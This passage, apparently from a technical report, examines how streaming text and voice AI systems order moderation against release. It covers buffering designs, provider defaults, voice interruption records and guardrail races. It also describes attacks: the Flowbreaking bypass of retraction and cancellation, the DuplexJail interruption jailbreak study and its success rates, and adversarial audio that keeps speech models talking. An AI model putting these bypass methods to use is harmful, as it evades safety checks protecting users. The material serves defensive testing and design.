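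Without streaming, the observer sees one transfer instead of hundreds of chunks, which removes most of the detail. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of ten models had written a reply. Their accuracy was 23.1% using only the reply's total size, compared with 86.9% using the sizes of the bursts within it. But an observer can still tell from the total size whether an answer was short or long, and can roughly estimate the number of tokens from the time before it arrives.

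When the system sends a reply only once it is complete, the user sees nothing while it is being generated. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds. To hide the total size and time as well, the system must add filler up to a preset size and hold the finished reply until a preset time, which might extend the wait to ten seconds. Few people would accept that delay in a conversation, but it matters much less for unattended work, such as sorting documents overnight.

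## Checking that moderation acts before release

Holding a reply until it is complete gives the operator time to check all of it. With a streamed reply, the operator needs a rule about order that applies to every chunk. The moderation software, or checker, must return its verdict on a chunk before that chunk's release point. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is the time of the verdict on the reply up to and including chunk *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the chunk's release point, the rule is

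$$v_i \le r_i \quad \text{for every chunk } i$$

When a rejection comes after the chunk is released, the exposure window is *v*<sub>i</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>. The verdict must cover the new chunk together with the text before it, because a chunk that is harmless alone can complete a harmful sentence.

The release point is normally when the operator's server sends the chunk to the network. A check in the user's browser comes too late, because users control their browsers and can read whatever their browsers receive.

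### Four designs

| Design | Order of events | Keeps the rule? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply first | Generate everything, check it, release it | Yes | The user sees nothing until the end |
| Check each chunk and wait | Generate a chunk, pause, check it, release it, resume | Yes | Every check lengthens the reply |
| Parallel buffer | Hold and check one chunk while the model generates the next | Yes | A short delay at the start |
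| Release first, retract later | Release each token at once and check it afterwards | No | The user may read or save rejected text |

Keeping the rule guarantees only that a verdict exists in time. If the checker wrongly passes a harmful chunk, the user still sees it.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built for the parallel design. The server collects tokens until it reaches a punctuation mark, then holds that chunk and sends the whole reply so far to a small language model trained to spot harmful content. Meanwhile, the main model generates the next chunk. If the text passes, the server releases the held chunk. If it fails, the server stops generation, and the user never receives the held chunk.

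They also give formulas for the total time. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the reply, *M* the number of chunks, *D* the time for one check and *s* the model's speed in tokens per second. Then

$$T_{\text{generate}} = \frac{N}{s} \qquad T_{\text{whole}} = \frac{N}{s} + D \qquad T_{\text{wait}} = \frac{N}{s} + MD$$

$$T_{\text{parallel}} = \frac{N}{s} + (M-1)\,\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{s}\right)$$

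Here Δ is how long each check keeps running after the next chunk has been generated. If checks are faster than generation, Δ is zero and only the final check adds time, because the model has nothing left to generate while that check runs.

The average reply in the test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. At 50 tokens per second, generation takes 3.2 seconds. Each ten-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds, which is longer than a check, so Δ is zero. With the parallel buffer, the total is 3.236 seconds. Waiting for each check adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds, for a total of 3.776 seconds. The same assumptions give the time from the start of generation until the user first sees text.

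| Design | First text | Last text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply first | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Check each chunk and wait | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Parallel buffer | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Release first, retract later | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |

On these numbers, releasing output before moderation checks it saves about a fifth of a second at the start and almost nothing at the end, which is a weak reason to break the rule, at least for text.

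The parallel buffer helps less when the model is fast or the checker is slow. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31 milliseconds, so each check slightly delays the next. The formula gives 107 milliseconds of added delay, though Yu and colleagues report 102.5. If a check took 300 milliseconds at the original 50 tokens per second, the parallel buffer would add 1.8 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds if the system waited for each check.

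These estimates come from replayed replies and use the same average check time throughout. A real checker has its own queue and slows down under load, and an attacker may be able to overload it. A slow checker makes the user wait in a buffered design, but if the server releases text first, more text reaches the user before the check finishes.

### How much the user sees when text goes out first

If *d* is the delay between releasing a token and acting on its verdict, and *t* is the interval between tokens, the number of further tokens that the user has received by then is about

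$$n = \frac{d}{t}$$

At 50 tokens per second, *t* is 20 milliseconds, so a 36-millisecond check lets through about two more tokens. A 500-millisecond check lets through 25, enough for a full sentence.

The delay has to include the time spent collecting text for the check. With ten-token chunks, the first token in a chunk is 180 milliseconds old when the last one arrives and the check begins. Its delay is therefore 216 milliseconds, and about 11 more tokens have followed it by the time the check finishes. Faster models release more tokens before the check finishes. At 320 tokens per second, they release 11 or 12 during the 36-millisecond check alone, instead of two.

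An average delay can also hide the cases that matter. A dangerous quantity or a person's address may take only a few tokens, so even a short exposure window can release either in full.

### Why retraction doesn't recall the text

A server retracts an answer by sending the browser or app another message to delete the displayed text. By then, the user may have read or copied the text, a screen recorder or browser tool may have saved it, and another program may have acted on it. The deletion may also fail because the browser or app ignores the message or loses its connection before receiving it.

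The best-known examples are two ordering faults described in Evron's Flowbreaking disclosure of November 2024. In the first, mentioned earlier, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT replaced answers after displaying them, which left the deleted text visible in the browser's record of the network traffic. In the second, ChatGPT left a partial answer on the screen after the user cancelled it, although it retracted similar answers that ran to completion. Evron concluded that cancelling the answer had also cancelled the moderation check.

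The cancellation may not have stopped the check. The check could have continued on the server after the cancellation closed the route for sending a retraction, and a user would have seen the same result. The repair depends on which happened, because the operator has to keep the checker running after a cancellation if it stopped, or deliver the verdict by another route if it continued. Either way, the text had left the server unchecked. With a buffered design, a user who cancelled would have been left only with text that had passed the check.

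The disclosure has other limits. It is a vendor's blog post, and its account of the architecture is only Evron's "best guess". The examples stopped working within hours or weeks, so other researchers could not easily repeat them. The post calls the affected ChatGPT model o1-mini in one place and 4o-mini in another. It includes no response from Microsoft or OpenAI, and when it was written, Evron's company had not yet told the provider about the most serious example, which concerned self-harm.

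In a link-blog note, Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who helped introduce the term "prompt injection", doubted that *LLM Flowbreaking* described a new class of vulnerability. He argued that anyone who displays text should expect users to be able to save it, because screen-capture software is widely available. He described retracting displayed text as closer to "safety theatre" than to a serious defence. He had also seen retraction go wrong when Claude 2 deleted a nearly finished clean-up of a podcast transcript because the hosts had begun to discuss bomb threats.

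Willison is right that retraction can't stop someone who wants the text from getting it. It may still help someone who didn't ask for it, such as a distressed person who might otherwise reread a harmful passage. It can also keep rejected text out of the conversation's history, if the server deletes it from there as well. Retraction is therefore worth keeping as a fallback for when the checker approves text and then rejects it after processing more of the reply.

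### The accuracy cost of judging fragments

A buffer gives the checker time, but the checker must still decide with less context than a complete reply would provide. A refusal and a harmful answer can begin in similar ways. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for Qwen3Guard, a family of checkers with separate versions for complete and streamed replies. Averaged over six test sets, the larger version for complete replies has an F1 score of 83.6 out of 100, while its streaming counterpart has 80.4. The two models were trained separately, so the missing context may not account for the whole gap.

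Accuracy falls much more when a team runs a checker designed for complete replies on fragments. On Yu and colleagues' test set, the open checker WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4 on complete replies. When it judged the same kind of reply piece by piece, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. LlamaGuard 3, another open checker, had an F1 score of 91.8 on complete replies and wrongly flagged 59% of the safe ones when it judged them piece by piece.

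Repeated checks also give the checker more chances to be wrong. If each check has an independent chance *p* of flagging a safe reply, the chance of at least one false alarm in *M* checks is

$$1-(1-p)^M$$

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% when checking 16 chunks and 55% when checking 160 tokens one at a time. Consecutive checks cover almost the same text, so their errors tend to coincide and the real chances should be lower. The calculation still helps explain why checking every token can produce so many false alarms. One remedy, which Kavumba and colleagues borrow from Qwen3Guard, is to act only after two consecutive tokens are flagged. The server then has to hold the text for one more token, or users could see the first flagged token before moderation acts.

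Training on partial replies helps more. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete replies, it detected 61% of unsafe replies within two chunks on WildGuardTest, a public set of test conversations. Adding partial replies to the training data raised this to 89%. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two "sentences" and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe replies.

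The software that divides the text also splits it at commas, so a "sentence" is often only a clause. The count starts at the beginning of the reply rather than where the harm begins, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how much harmful text users would see. SentGuard detected about 80% of unsafe replies at the first chunk. In the rest, at least one chunk would have reached the user, though it might have been harmless.

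False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, a 7.4% false-alarm rate would mean stopping about 74 safe replies for each harmful one in the traffic. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the safe replies in such tests deal with sensitive subjects. An operator still needs to measure the rate on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

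### Forecasting harm before it appears

Most streaming checkers look for the point at which the text has become harmful. Kavumba and colleagues trained theirs, called StreamGuard, to estimate whether a partial reply is likely to become harmful. For each partial reply in the training data, four language models each wrote four possible continuations. An existing checker scored the 16 completed replies for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

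$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} h_k$$

Here *h*<sub>k</sub> is the harm score of continuation *k*, from 0 to 1. A neutral opening gets a low score even if the original reply later became harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. A sentence that introduces dangerous instructions gets a high score before any instruction appears.

The researchers tested when alarms were raised on 813 unsafe replies in which the first unsafe sentence was already marked. StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, raised it later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard model was on time in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%. On a separate set of safe replies that resemble unsafe ones, the two had nearly equal false-alarm rates, 4.5% and 4.6%.

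This definition of "on time" is generous because it counts an alarm at the end of the unsafe sentence, when a service that released each token immediately would already have displayed that sentence. The unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the replies, so the test provides little evidence about answers that become harmful later. The checker that scored the training continuations was a Qwen3Guard model, so StreamGuard may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

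Forecasting also means stopping replies because of text that might have followed. When the researchers trained StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Some replies that begin badly turn into warnings or refusals, and a more cautious forecast stops more of them.

Each moderation decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, less time than the tested language models needed to generate a token, so a server can hold each token until the decision arrives with little visible delay. A good forecast reduces the overhead of buffering, but the server still needs to buffer, because even an early warning fails if the server releases the text before acting on the warning.

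### Withholding the chunk that completes a violation

Some rules, such as bans on fixed combinations of words, need no judgement about meaning, so an operator can ask for an exact guarantee. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studies rules that a reply breaks once two text patterns have both appeared anywhere in it. Before releasing each new chunk, the software adds it to the text so far and checks the rules. If the chunk completes a forbidden pair, the software withholds it and ends the stream.

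Dividing the text into chunks can change the result of a moderation check. A rule against the whole word "cat" matches when the text so far ends in "cat", but no longer matches if the next chunk begins with "s". A pattern can also start in one chunk and end many chunks later, so rechecking only the last few words may miss it. Frost's software records every partial match and updates the record as characters arrive. He proves that, for this kind of rule, the software withholds the same chunk as a full rescan of the reply would, however the text is divided.

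He then tested two implementations, in Python and TypeScript, on 1,653 cases made by splitting known violations at every possible point and on 100,000 random cases. Both implementations gave the same result as the full rescan every time. For a reply of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the Python version took 30 milliseconds in total, compared with 97 for rescanning. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds compared with 29, so rescanning, which is simpler, is adequate for services that send large chunks.

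The result is about order and consistency, and Frost does not claim that the rules catch much harmful content. A paraphrase, a misspelling or a look-alike letter from another alphabet would get past them. The first half of a forbidden pair may also have reached the user before the second half appears. Frost is a founder of the company whose product he tested, and nobody outside it had reproduced the results. This is less of a concern than it would be for a claim about harm detection, because there is a proof and the test software is public.

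### What the major providers do by default

Many teams use a provider's moderation, and one setting can determine whether it acts before release. The Azure and AWS documentation is from April 2026, and NVIDIA's is from June.

| Service | Default when streaming with checks on | Other mode |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Holds and checks each chunk, then releases it | Asynchronous Filter releases text immediately |
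| Amazon Bedrock | Holds and checks one or more chunks, then releases them | Asynchronous mode releases chunks immediately |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Releases each chunk, then checks it | `stream_first: False` checks before release |

Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that Azure's asynchronous mode will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens per second. In one of Microsoft's examples, when the filter rejects copyrighted song lyrics, its verdict covers nearly 1,000 characters already sent. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and tells developers who choose the asynchronous mode to remove rejected text in their own software.

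Azure's asynchronous messages include `check_offset`, the position up to which the filter has fully checked the text. An application's server could restore the ordering rule by holding everything beyond that position, though it would lose much of the speed that made the mode attractive. In Microsoft's example of a reply that passes, the last verdict arrives after the message that marks the end of the text, so an application that stops reading at that message would miss the verdict.

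Bedrock's modes work similarly. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the asynchronous mode may let inappropriate content through until the scan finishes, and then blocks later chunks. It also can't mask sensitive information, so a team that relies on Bedrock to hide names or account numbers would lose that protection by switching to it. Reviewers can check which mode an application uses by searching its code for `streamProcessingMode`, which AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists as a field of the streaming interface.

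NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers run themselves, and they have to turn on streaming for checked output. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists a default chunk size of 200 tokens, and by default the toolkit releases each chunk before checking it. At 50 tokens per second, a chunk takes four seconds to fill, so a user could read most of it before the check begins. Setting `stream_first` to false makes the check run before release, but the user then waits those four seconds for the first text unless the developer also chooses smaller chunks. The toolkit carries over only 50 tokens from one chunk to the next by default, which may be too few to recognise a violation that builds up slowly.

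A developer can unintentionally change whether moderation happens before release while trying to fix slow streaming. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, says that some users whose text arrived from Azure slowly and in large pieces solved the problem by switching to the Asynchronous Filter. The large pieces were a sign that Azure was checking the text before releasing it. The page also suggests a function called `smoothStream`, which evens out the display of text after it arrives without changing the filter.

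### Confirming the order in a running system

A reviewer can confirm that the system follows its moderation setting by slowing the checker down. In a test environment, the operator adds five seconds to every check and records when text reaches the client. No text should arrive for at least five seconds. If it arrives at the usual time, the server is releasing it before the check finishes. The test needs no harmful content, and it works even if the checker is normally fast enough to hide the fault.

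Operators can't slow the checker in a hosted service, but they can test it with a harmless marker phrase. Microsoft says that Azure, for example, lets customers add their own terms to a blocklist. The tester adds the phrase to the blocklist, has the model produce it, and searches the raw data that reached the client, because the screen may show only what remains after a retraction. Finding the phrase proves a fault, but its absence is weaker evidence that moderation acts before release, because a word list may run faster than the models that judge meaning.

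Both tests should include replies that end abnormally. The tester can cancel partway through, drop the connection, make the checker time out, and end a reply without punctuation so that the last chunk never looks complete. If the checker returns no verdict, the text should stay in the buffer. For each chunk, the server's log should record the time of the verdict, the time of release and the last position the verdict covered, so that a reviewer can find any chunk released too early.

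## Checking turn-taking and interruption in voice systems

Text reaches the reader almost as soon as the server sends it, but generated speech waits in a buffer until it is played. When the user talks over the assistant, the software must stop the sound and work out how much the user heard. Listeners will notice if the sound doesn't stop. But if the software misjudges what the user heard, the model continues from an inaccurate record of the conversation, and the error may not show until several turns later.

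### Three records of one reply

After a barge-in, there are three versions of the assistant's reply: what the model generated, what the server sent and what the user heard. Each is usually shorter than the one before.

Suppose a bank's assistant generates eight seconds of speech: "Your transfer is ready to send. It will go to a new account ending in 4471. Shall I go ahead?" The caller says "Yes, fine" after hearing only two seconds, enough to learn that a transfer is ready but not where it will go. The server has sent six seconds by then. If the model's record contains the full reply, the "yes" looks like consent to pay a new account.

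To make the three versions match again, the software has to cancel generation, flush the unplayed audio from the buffer, and truncate the model's record to the part the user heard.

| Step | If it is missing | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The server keeps sending audio, so the assistant may start talking again | A stray fragment arrives after the flush and plays |
| Flush | The assistant talks over the user until the buffer is empty | The user hears slightly more than the record contains |
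| Truncate | The next reply relies on words the user never heard | The next reply may start from the old record |

In OpenAI's Realtime API for voice applications, the server cancels the reply when it detects the user's speech. Over WebRTC or SIP, the server tracks playback, so it also truncates its record of the reply. Over a WebSocket, the client has to stop playback and request the truncation. An application that handles interruptions correctly over WebRTC may therefore fail after moving to a WebSocket, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

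Push-to-talk applications turn speech detection off, so the client has to send the cancellation as well. Over WebRTC, it must also clear the input buffer when the user presses the button. Otherwise, sound from before the press could become part of the new turn.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, handles part of an interruption. According to *Building Voice Agents*, which covers the JavaScript version, the toolkit sends the truncation over a WebSocket but leaves the developer to stop local playback. The toolkit updates its own copy of the conversation only when the server confirms the truncation. Until then, a tool that reads this copy could receive words the user never heard.

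The playback position is harder to measure on telephone calls because the audio passes through another company's network after it leaves the application. The Python version of OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide* recommends a playback tracker for these calls, so that the cut matches what was actually played. Without one, the software may treat everything the model generated as heard by the caller.

The code in the OpenAI forum question *How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation on speech interruption* sends a marker after each audio chunk so that the telephone service can acknowledge playback. But when the user interrupts, it uses elapsed time to decide where to truncate the conversation record. If the timer starts when the application sends the first chunk, 400 milliseconds of network delay adds about one unheard word to the record. The error grows if the network stalls, because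 playback pauses while the timer keeps running.

### When the reported position is wrong

When a client reports an interruption and the playback position, Deepgram's speech synthesis server returns the text spoken before that point and the text left unspoken. Deepgram's *Interruption Handling* tells developers to stop playback first, without waiting for the server, and to discard any audio that arrives before the server confirms the interruption. The developer then adds only the spoken text to the language model's record of the conversation.

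This depends on the client sending a correct position. If the client leaves it out, the server returns neither piece of text and reports the total audio it generated as the amount played. A developer who relied on that figure would conclude that the user had heard everything.

Deepgram measures the playback position from the start of the session, but a developer might easily reset the counter at each turn. If the user interrupts the first reply after 5,000 milliseconds and the second after 2,340, the reset counter sends 2,340. This is lower than the previous position, so the server ignores the interruption and issues a warning. If the user instead interrupts the second reply after 6,000 milliseconds, the server accepts the number but records that the user heard only about one second of that reply. A test with a single interruption would not find either error. Deepgram also ignores a second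 interruption that arrives while it is still processing the first.

When it is unclear how much the user heard, it is better to cut the conversation record early and have the assistant repeat anything that matters. A record that is too short makes the assistant repeat itself, which is annoying but usually safe, while one that is too long may lead it to skip a warning or accept consent to something the user didn't hear.

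When a user interrupts a reply, OpenAI keeps no final transcript of it, because it can't align the text with the audio precisely enough to cut both at the same word. A reviewer who searches the final transcripts will therefore miss a harmful answer that the user interrupted after hearing part of it. The operator should store the transcript in an audit log as it arrives, outside the conversation record, along with the position of the cut. If the user runs the client, the log should mark that position as reported by the client and unverified.

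A cough can falsely interrupt a voice agent. If no words follow, a LiveKit agent by default waits and then resumes. Campbell notes that it may replay part of the sentence, so callers on noisy lines hear the assistant repeat itself. He recommends the toolkit's adaptive mode, which uses an audio model to distinguish a real interruption from a brief "mm-hmm". Developers can also require a minimum number of words or a minimum length of speech. Both filters make the agent slower to react to a short "stop", so a test of false interruptions should also measure how long the agent takes to stop for a real one.

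### Checking speech before the model answers

Speech moderation can check the user's words before the model answers or the assistant's words while the audio plays. By default, OpenAI's server starts a reply as soon as it detects the end of the user's turn, and it transcribes the user's speech separately, so the reply may be under way before a checker has any transcript to read. To check the user's words first, developers can turn off automatic replies and request each one after the check passes, which adds some delay.

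LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards an application's requests to model providers, works this way. Its *Realtime API Guardrails* explains that the proxy turns off automatic replies when a session begins and checks each transcript before requesting a reply. If it blocks a turn, it cancels any reply in progress and has the model speak a warning instead.

Three details in this design need testing. LiteLLM's sample client sends new turn-detection settings after it connects, and those settings omit the option for automatic replies. OpenAI turns that option on by default, so the model could start answering before the check unless the proxy changes the client's settings too. The proxy also forwards the audio unchanged, and LiteLLM lists no step that deletes a blocked turn from the conversation. If the audio stays there, a later reply could draw on it. Finally, if an operator selects a checker that doesn't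 support this mode, the proxy logs an error and starts without it, leaving every voice session unprotected.

A tester can find the first and last of these faults by delaying the check by five seconds, as with text. If the assistant answers before the five seconds are up, either the reply isn't waiting for the check or the check isn't running.

Even when the check runs before the model responds, the checker reads a transcript, while a speech-to-speech model processes the audio itself. OpenAI advises developers to treat the transcript as a rough guide to what the user said. If a request that should be blocked is mistranscribed, it could pass the check and the model could still answer it. This is one reason to check the reply as well.

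Preventing users from interrupting the assistant can cause a separate fault. According to OpenAI's *server events* reference, if a developer turns interruptions off but leaves automatic replies on, the server may fail to create a reply while the model is still responding. A user who says "no, wait" could then get no answer.

### Checking speech while it plays

The Agents SDK's realtime guardrails check the assistant's transcript as it grows. The Python version supports only these output checks for voice, so a team that moves a text agent to voice has to build any check on the user's words separately. In the JavaScript version, the check runs by default after every 100 characters and again on the final transcript. OpenAI says this often stops unsafe speech before the user hears it, because speaking takes longer than generating the transcript.

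The opening of a reply gets the least protection, since the server has had little time to get ahead of playback. Suppose speech runs at 15 characters per second, playback starts 0.2 seconds after the first transcript text arrives, and a check takes 0.3 seconds. If the server produces speech *k* times as fast as it plays, and the first check covers *m* characters, the time the user has been listening when the verdict arrives is

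$$h = \frac{m}{15k} + 0.3 - 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

| First check runs after | Speech produced at 1.5 times playback speed | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 4.5 s | 2.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 500 characters | 22.3 s | 11.2 s | 3.4 s |
| 900 characters, the end of a one-minute reply | 40.1 s | 20.1 s | 6.1 s |

These figures are illustrative, but the toolkit does let developers choose 500 characters or postpone the check until the end of the reply. At three times playback speed, the default lets the user hear about six words before the first verdict. Running the first check after 30 characters would reduce the exposure to 0.8 seconds, though the checker would have less context. Holding the audio until the first check passes would remove the exposure, as a buffer does for text.

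The verdict must also trigger a flush of the client's audio buffer. Over a WebSocket, the client may already hold the rest of the reply and could keep playing it after the server cancels generation. If the user controls the client, the audio is released as soon as the server sends it.

Some applications respond to a violation by giving the model a new instruction mid-conversation. The server acknowledges the update, but according to OpenAI's *live conversations* guide, the times the server reports refer to the delivery of context, not to speech or playback. An acknowledgement is therefore not evidence that the audio now playing follows the instruction.

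### A race in the guardrails themselves

The Agents SDK runs its checks as separate tasks so that they don't hold up the conversation, which means a long reply can have several checks in progress at once. The Python version previously used a single true-or-false flag to record whether a check had already stopped the assistant. Each check read the flag when it started and set it after finding a violation. If two checks started before either had set the flag, both could interrupt the assistant. The second interruption might cut off whatever the assistant said in place of the blocked reply.

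The flag also stayed set until the turn ended, and checks that started in the meantime did nothing. If a new reply began before the reset, its opening could have gone unchecked.

OpenAI's developers replaced the flag with a list of the replies that a check has already stopped. Each check now searches the list when it starts and again after finding a violation. If the reply is still not listed, the check adds it before doing anything else. Tasks of this kind can switch only at marked points in the code, and there is none between the second search and the addition, so two checks should no longer both interrupt the same reply. NewReleases' *github openai/openai-agents-python v0.2.7*, a release notice, lists the change as "Realtime: one guardrail trip event per response".

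The fix doesn't affect the race between a check and the audio, so a slow verdict can still arrive after the user has heard the words. Tests should also cover the case where a verdict on one reply arrives during the next. The software should then record any violation without cutting off the later reply.

The developers' test for the fix is a good pattern for testing other race conditions. It starts two checks on one reply, makes both wait, releases them together and confirms that exactly one interruption follows. This forces the dangerous order instead of waiting for it to occur under ordinary load.

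### What DuplexJail measured

*Duplex Jail* (Roh et al., September 2026) measured how models react to speech that arrives while they are answering, which correct records and well-placed checks don't determine. It used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench set and 200 from HarmBench. The table shows how often the paper's main spoken attack prompt succeeded on four open models, depending on when the prompt arrived. The rates are averages over three runs.

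| Model and request set | No added speech | At the end of the request | 0.5 s later | 1 s later | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | 40.3% |
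| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 25.7% |

For PersonaPlex on AdvBench, about 25 of the 34 percentage points that the prompt added did not require an interruption. Roughly 34 of the 520 requests succeeded with no added speech, 162 with a follow-up after the reply, and 210 with an interruption one second after the request. The remaining nine points far exceed the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of less than two points in both conditions.

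The HarmBench results don't confirm that advantage. The best interruption of PersonaPlex beat the follow-up by only two points, and its standard deviation was 4.6 points. For PersonaPlex-RL, the prompt worked better at the end of the request or after the reply than at either delay.

The way Roh and colleagues chose the prompt may explain part of the difference. They screened candidates by interrupting PersonaPlex on AdvBench requests and kept the ones that worked best. This favours wording that works well for interrupting that model on those requests. They did not use HarmBench to choose the prompt, so it is the fairer test. Its results support the claim that added speech can weaken the PersonaPlex models' refusals, but provide little evidence that interrupting weakens them more than following up does.

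An attacker wouldn't need precise timing to get the AdvBench result. Roh and colleagues also tried waiting for the model to begin a refusal, which requires access to its text as it is generated. This succeeded 35.6% of the time for PersonaPlex, less often than the fixed one-second delay. In a wider test of delays on AdvBench, the attack success rate for both PersonaPlex models peaked near one second and stayed above the baseline for delays of up to ten seconds.

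FLM-Audio was most vulnerable before it started speaking. Adding a different prompt half a second after the request raised its rate from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. Roh and colleagues estimated from recordings without added speech that the model would have been talking by then in only 5.4% of AdvBench trials. A test that interrupted only after the assistant started speaking would have missed most of these cases.

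BayLing-Duplex's lower rates may only reflect answers that the interruption cut short. A harmful answer that stops after three words counts as safe, just as a refusal does, even though the model might resume it if asked to continue.

The models also ran under different conditions, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking the four. Both PersonaPlex models had a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, while FLM-Audio's interface doesn't accept one and BayLing-Duplex malfunctioned when given one. The tests used clean synthetic speech in one voice, and none of the models was a commercial service with its own moderation.

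### What existing tests measure

Researchers usually distinguish three events in tests of turn-taking. In their work on DuplexSLA, Zhang and colleagues define a pause as a silence in which the user still holds the turn, an interruption as a new thought that should make the assistant yield, and a backchannel as a short response that shouldn't. Their test suite has 2,100 cases covering these events and three styles of tool call, including calls made while the model is still speaking. It considers both the timing and the correctness of each call.

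Full-Duplex-Bench, which measured how often Moshi spoke during a user's pause, has later versions that cover overlapping speech and conversations of several turns. Roh and colleagues also cite MTR-DuplexBench, which covers conversations of many rounds.

Such tests measure a model's behaviour, so good results don't show that an application keeps the right record. Errors in the record may come from the client that reports the playback position or the proxy that changes a setting. A fast reaction to interruption isn't evidence of safe behaviour either. Roh and colleagues cite a study in which further training to make PersonaPlex more interactive weakened its safety, so a team that adopts a version with better turn-taking should repeat its refusal tests.

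Configuration files can mislead reviewers too. Campbell explains that LiveKit's maximum wait has no effect when the transcription service decides when a turn ends. When a speech-to-speech model detects turns itself, LiveKit ignores most of its own interruption settings. A reviewer might record a limit of 2.5 seconds that isn't in force, so reviewers have to measure the actual wait from timed recordings.

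### Testing a running application

A harmless counting exercise can test whether the conversation record matches what the user heard, even in a hosted service. The tester asks the assistant to count slowly from one to forty, interrupts partway through, and then asks for the last number it said. A recording from the loudspeaker gives the correct answer. If the user heard "eleven" and the assistant answers "forty", the software probably didn't truncate the record at the interruption. One wrong answer is weak evidence because language models make mistakes, but repeated answers well above the last number recorded suggest a fault.

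The tester should interrupt at different moments, including just before the first sound, in the middle of a word, and while audio is still playing after generation has finished. Some trials should include two interruptions in quick succession. If a fault affects 5% of interruptions and trials are independent, about 60 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a test environment, the tester can also delay the cancellation by half a second or drop the truncation message, then check that the problem appears in the logs.

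Safety tests need the same variation in timing. The tester should run each harmful request without added speech, then with the same added speech at the end of the request, in the gap before the answer, during the answer and after it. Without the trials before and after the answer, the tester can't tell whether the interruption caused a failure or the words would have worked at any time. The tester should also check the logs to confirm that the added speech was played. In the trials meant to follow FLM-Audio's reply, Roh and colleagues' software played the prompt in only 48.1% of AdvBench cases and 40.0% of HarmBench cases, so the small changes in those results are hard to interpret.

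Testers should score a recording of what the user could hear, as Roh and colleagues did, rather than the text the model generated. They can score the speech before and after the interruption separately and record how many seconds of harmful speech played. They should also count refusals, silence and cut-off answers separately, and ask the system to continue after each cut-off answer.

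## Delay attacks and actions on outdated input

Delay makes users of a live system wait or give up, and the system may then act on information it checked earlier that is no longer true. An assistant that looks up a fare, spends ten seconds composing its next step and then books the flight is relying on a ten-second-old price. If an attacker stretches the ten seconds to thirty, the price has three times as long to change.

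Suppose the fare changes at random, on average once every *m* seconds. The chance that it changes during a delay of *D* seconds is

$$1 - e^{-D/m}$$

If a fact changes at random, once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during the delay is 15% for a ten-second delay and 39% for a thirty-second one. Someone who controls the fact, such as the owner of the web page, can improve these odds by timing the change to fall within the delay, which is easier when the delay is longer. None of the studies below combined a delay attack with a change in the data, so this link is inferred rather than measured.

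### Audio that keeps a model talking

A speech model stops speaking when it produces a marker that ends the reply. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (*Never Stop Speaking*, 2026) added very faint noise to recorded speech, tuned so that the model rarely produced that marker. This was a white-box attack, meaning they had full access to each model's internals. They capped replies at 1,024 tokens because their computing resources were limited.

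| Open model | Average reply to clean audio | Average reply to altered audio | Replies that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio (1.5 billion parameters) | 198 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat (8 billion) | 214 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio (7 billion) | 187 tokens | 913 tokens | 83% |

Random noise did not have this effect. The extra output was mostly silence between fragments of speech, and the words barely changed, so a reviewer who read only the transcripts would probably notice nothing.

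The cap kept replies from growing to much more than five times their normal length, and nobody knows how long they would have run without it. Peak memory rose only modestly, from 8.9 to 10.8 gigabytes for the smallest model, so the attack mainly increases processor time.

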